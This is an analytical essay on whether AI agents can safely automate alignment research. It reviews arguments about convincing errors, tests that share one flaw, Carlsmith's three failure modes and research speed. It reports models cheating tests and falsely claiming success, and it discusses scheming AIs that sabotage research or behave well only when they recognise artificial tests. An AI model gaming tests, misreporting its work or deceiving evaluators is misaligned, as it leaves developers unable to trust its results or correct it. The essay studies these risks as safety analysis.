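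People also disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because present methods seemed likely to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 per cent, down from 40–50 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, little of the problem remains to be deferred.

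*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but concludes that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, it misbehaves five times as often in total. Researchers could help settle this by measuring how much serious harm AI systems cause as people trust them with more, rather than how often they fail a fixed test.

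Großmann (2026), in *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient*, argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. Human values differ and change, and AI systems may change them. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can verify an alignment property for every possible AI system. But Großmann acknowledges that these proofs concern the worst case. A developer needs to verify only its own system, which it could design to be easier to check.

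The point about changing values is stronger. If alignment means fitting in with a changing society, it is more like maintenance than a research problem, much as DEC had to keep rewriting XCON's rules as long as it sold new computers. An AI might help maintain alignment in this sense, but it could never finish the job. The argument applies less to the narrower aim of building a system that isn't secretly working against its developers, since that aim doesn't change with public opinion.

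### Convincing mistakes without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if developers have ruled out scheming, automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

1. Before deploying a new system, a developer needs a sound estimate of the probability that it is scheming.
2. Making that estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically.
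3. Agents that learn from human judgement will learn its errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss those same errors.
4. In most fields later results would expose the mistakes, but here the developer might discover them only by deploying a misaligned system.

A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Few people could define what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can tell whether a picture contains one. It is much harder to tell whether a model that is honest in a simulated office will be honest in a real one. Nineteenth-century physicists made a mistake of judgement when they widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists eventually corrected it with experiments and a better theory, and the delay did no great harm.

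Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, so Bowkis and colleagues also explain why people would find an agent's mistakes harder to catch. One reason is that training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers. Suppose a thousand research results contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the reviewers catch 5 errors instead of 50. The work seems ten times as good, but they still miss 45 errors.

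Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for example, save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name and change its behavior. Later agents may offer arguments that no person can follow. They will also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Many of the agents will be copies of one model, with the same blind spots. If agents also invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

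There is some evidence that models produce work that only looks successful. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch most of this cheating now because they can run the code. The argument depends on cheating becoming harder to catch as the tasks get harder to check.

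People who know that agents' research is unreliable may not be so easily misled. They can give it less weight, so that a million papers change their minds only as much as a few thousand written by people would. Automation would then be disappointing rather than dangerous. This is a good reply for a cautious reader with plenty of time, but a developer under pressure to release a system has a reason to give the research too much weight, and nobody knows how much it should get.

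Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could weaken their own case. In one, a team hides errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts and agents work on a problem solved too recently for the answer to be in the agents' training data. If people regularly found the hidden errors and reached the right answers, there would be much less reason to expect convincing mistakes in alignment research. But deliberately hidden errors may differ from natural ones, so success on the second test would be better evidence.

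### Five tests with one flaw

Even if every study is correct, people can combine the evidence wrongly. Suppose a developer has five tests for misalignment, and each misses a misaligned model 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss the same model is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

But perhaps all five tests use artificial settings that a model could recognise. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned model does recognise them and behaves well throughout. Otherwise, each test misses the model about 5.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each test still misses 10 per cent of misaligned models overall, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. But the probability that all five miss is now

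0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05.

That is one in 20, or 5,000 times the earlier figure, although each test is exactly as accurate as before.

The table shows what a developer should conclude when a model passes every test. It assumes that the developer initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned model passes them all | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
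|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 0.001% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Five tests that share the flaw | 5% | 1 in 81 |
| Ten tests that share the flaw | 5% | 1 in 81 |
| Five that share the flaw and one independent test | 0.5% | 1 in 800 |

Doubling the number of similar tests barely reduces the risk, while adding a single test of a different kind reduces it tenfold. Agents can easily produce a hundred more tests like the ones they already have, so a large body of automated research could make people far too confident. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they used data from years of mostly rising house prices to estimate how often mortgages would default together.

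The size of the risk depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent figure, which I chose for the example. Developers could estimate the real figure by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many pass every test. If the tests share a flaw that lets 5 per cent of misaligned models through, about five out of 100 should pass. If none passed in a much larger and more varied sample, that would be evidence against a serious shared flaw, unless naturally misaligned models behave differently from the artificial ones.

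Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, so that people would have much less to read. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. But if all the original papers shared a false assumption, the new studies could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and be wrong for the same reason.

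### Carlsmith's three ways to fail

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people could aim for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then work with it, so the usual question of how they could align a superintelligence by themselves is the wrong one. Such a system should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also take this route, and it would probably be faster.

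This shows that the route exists if the problem is within human reach, but not that developers will take it carefully. Carlsmith describes three main ways to fail: people may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI may be scheming, or developers may not provide enough time and other resources.

Evaluation is easiest when there is a number to improve, such as a model's score on a benchmark. It is harder in ordinary science, but researchers can run experiments and check proofs, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. It is hardest in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right, as in much of philosophy. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual, because physicists could test it. Alignment includes all three kinds of work. A study of how often a model lies is ordinary science, but an overall argument that a new kind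 of system will be safe is at least partly conceptual.

People can also evaluate the source of an answer. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. So researchers need to learn how their AI systems behave as well as how to read the papers those systems write.

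Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to find better ways to judge conceptual work.

1. Researchers leave recent results in string theory, a specialised branch of physics, out of an AI's training data.
2. Physicists from other fields try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, using a method such as a debate between two AI systems.
3. The researchers compare the physicists' answers with the real results.
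4. They keep the methods that worked, and use them on alignment questions whose answers nobody knows.

They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. Automated researchers could run many such experiments. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because the AI running the experiments doesn't have to be good at philosophy, and people can check what it finds.

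The plan depends on the fourth step. In the weak-to-strong experiments of 2026, one method that worked very well in mathematics did only about half as well in coding, which is a reason for caution. Bowkis and colleagues add that most existing methods break a question into parts and combine the answers in a simple way, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain answers that may share a flaw. The plan would look much better if methods that helped people judge string theory also helped them judge forecasts and philosophical arguments without much adjustment. If methods repeatedly failed to carry over, that would be strong evidence against the plan.

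Scheming makes all of this harder, because a scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and it would mislead anyone studying its behaviour. Review that is good enough to catch honest mistakes may still miss deliberate ones. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and hoped that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research would be similar enough to be safe in the same way. Good evidence that an advanced model was strategically deceiving its developers across many tasks would undermine that hope.

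If scheming does appear, researchers might learn to detect and prevent it. If they can't, Carlsmith would consider using a scheming AI for work that people can check very thoroughly, but calls this scary and says it should be temporary. A developer in that position should first look for another plan.

Carlsmith offers no clever solution to the shortage of resources. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. Developers also have to pay for computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting. Even a trustworthy automated researcher needs time to do its research, so its developer might have to hold back more capable systems while it works. The case for automating alignment therefore does not support speeding up the rest of AI development.

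### Which research AI speeds up first

AI could speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind AI development, if it speeds up development more. Suppose the next generation of AI takes two years to build, and the alignment research it requires also takes two years. If AI makes the building ten times as fast and the research three times as fast, the new system is ready in 2.4 months and the research in eight. The research finishes 16 months earlier than it would have without AI, but the developer now has to hold the system back for more than five months, whereas without the speedups it wouldn't have had to wait.

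In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), Simon Lermen expects AI to make quicker progress on capabilities than on alignment, as people have. Capabilities research is easier to specify and check than alignment research, because a faster program or a better test score is easy to see.

A commenter on Lermen's essay guesses that AI is unlikely to make alignment research more than three times as fast, because experienced people must separate good research from research that only looks good. If this checking takes a third of all research time and AI can't speed it up, research can become at most three times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

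Another reply there is that if developers are going to automate capabilities research anyway, people who care about alignment should start automating alignment research sooner. In the example, an early start that made alignment research six times as fast would finish it in four months and cut the wait to 1.6 months. This reply assumes that deliberate effort can change how far alignment lags behind capabilities. It would be wrong if developers spent heavily on automating alignment research and the gap stayed the same.

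Some evidence suggests that effort helps. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike reported that Claude was writing almost all the research code and doing most of the transcript reading (transcripts are records of what models do). Later that year, AI agents at Anthropic found training methods that outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. But Leike warned that tasks such as judging which research is worth doing might become the bottleneck. These results also don't show that alignment is catching up with capabilities, since AI that writes research code is useful for both.

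The gap may also change as AI improves. Redwood Research describes the extra work needed to keep each new generation trustworthy as a tax on capabilities research. This work could be negligible or take ten times as much effort as the capabilities research. Redwood expects it to depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities research does. If so, the tax should fall as AI makes thinking more plentiful. Laboratories could test this by recording how long comparable projects of each kind take as their models improve.

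Lermen's deeper worry is that researchers, however many there are, may solve the easier parts of alignment and then reach problems that only a genius could solve, where human-level AI would be no help. A mathematician at Anthropic has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so a need for genius is no longer a good reason to think that AI can't help. But a computer could check that proof, and nobody has a comparable check for a new theory of alignment.

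Starting alignment research early also doesn't help if developers don't wait for the results. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers could leave even a fairly easy problem unsolved if each feared that a competitor would get ahead. In the example, holding back the new system for 5.6 months solves the problem completely, however slow alignment research is compared with the rest, but a developer with a rival one month behind may not feel able to wait that long.

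### Problems beyond alignment

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) argues for deferring problems other than alignment. Even an aligned superintelligence could do great harm if malicious people controlled it, or if its makers were wrong about ethics. Dickens lists eight such problems, including the welfare of AI systems, the treatment of animals and permanent mass unemployment. He doesn't expect researchers to settle these in the ten years or less that may remain, because philosophers have made so little progress on comparable questions in 300 years.

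Getting even one of the eight problems wrong could be catastrophic. If people had a 90 per cent chance of handling each one well, and the chances were independent, the probability of handling all eight well would be 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success on different problems to be correlated, because a society that reasons better will handle most of them better. In that case, the probability of handling all eight well could be much closer to 90 per cent. The correlation also gives people a reason to improve decision-making in general before they work on each problem separately.

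Dickens considers two ways to get more help from AI. Developers could build human-level AI, stop there, and use it to work on the remaining problems before anyone builds superintelligence. Or they could try to make a superintelligence that is good at philosophy and acts on what it finds. Neither is easy. People can't judge philosophical work reliably enough to train an AI on it, so AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Knowing the right answer also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Dickens points out that factory farming continues even though almost all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

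On balance, Dickens prefers to pause advanced AI development until people know how to handle these problems, because researchers can make so little progress on them in a decade. But Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable or that people would use the time well. The case for a pause would be weaker if human-level AI helped people reach lasting agreement on a few of these questions. Even then, some questions may have to be settled early. If people build very large numbers of AI systems before they know whether such systems can suffer, a correct answer ten years later won't undo any suffering.
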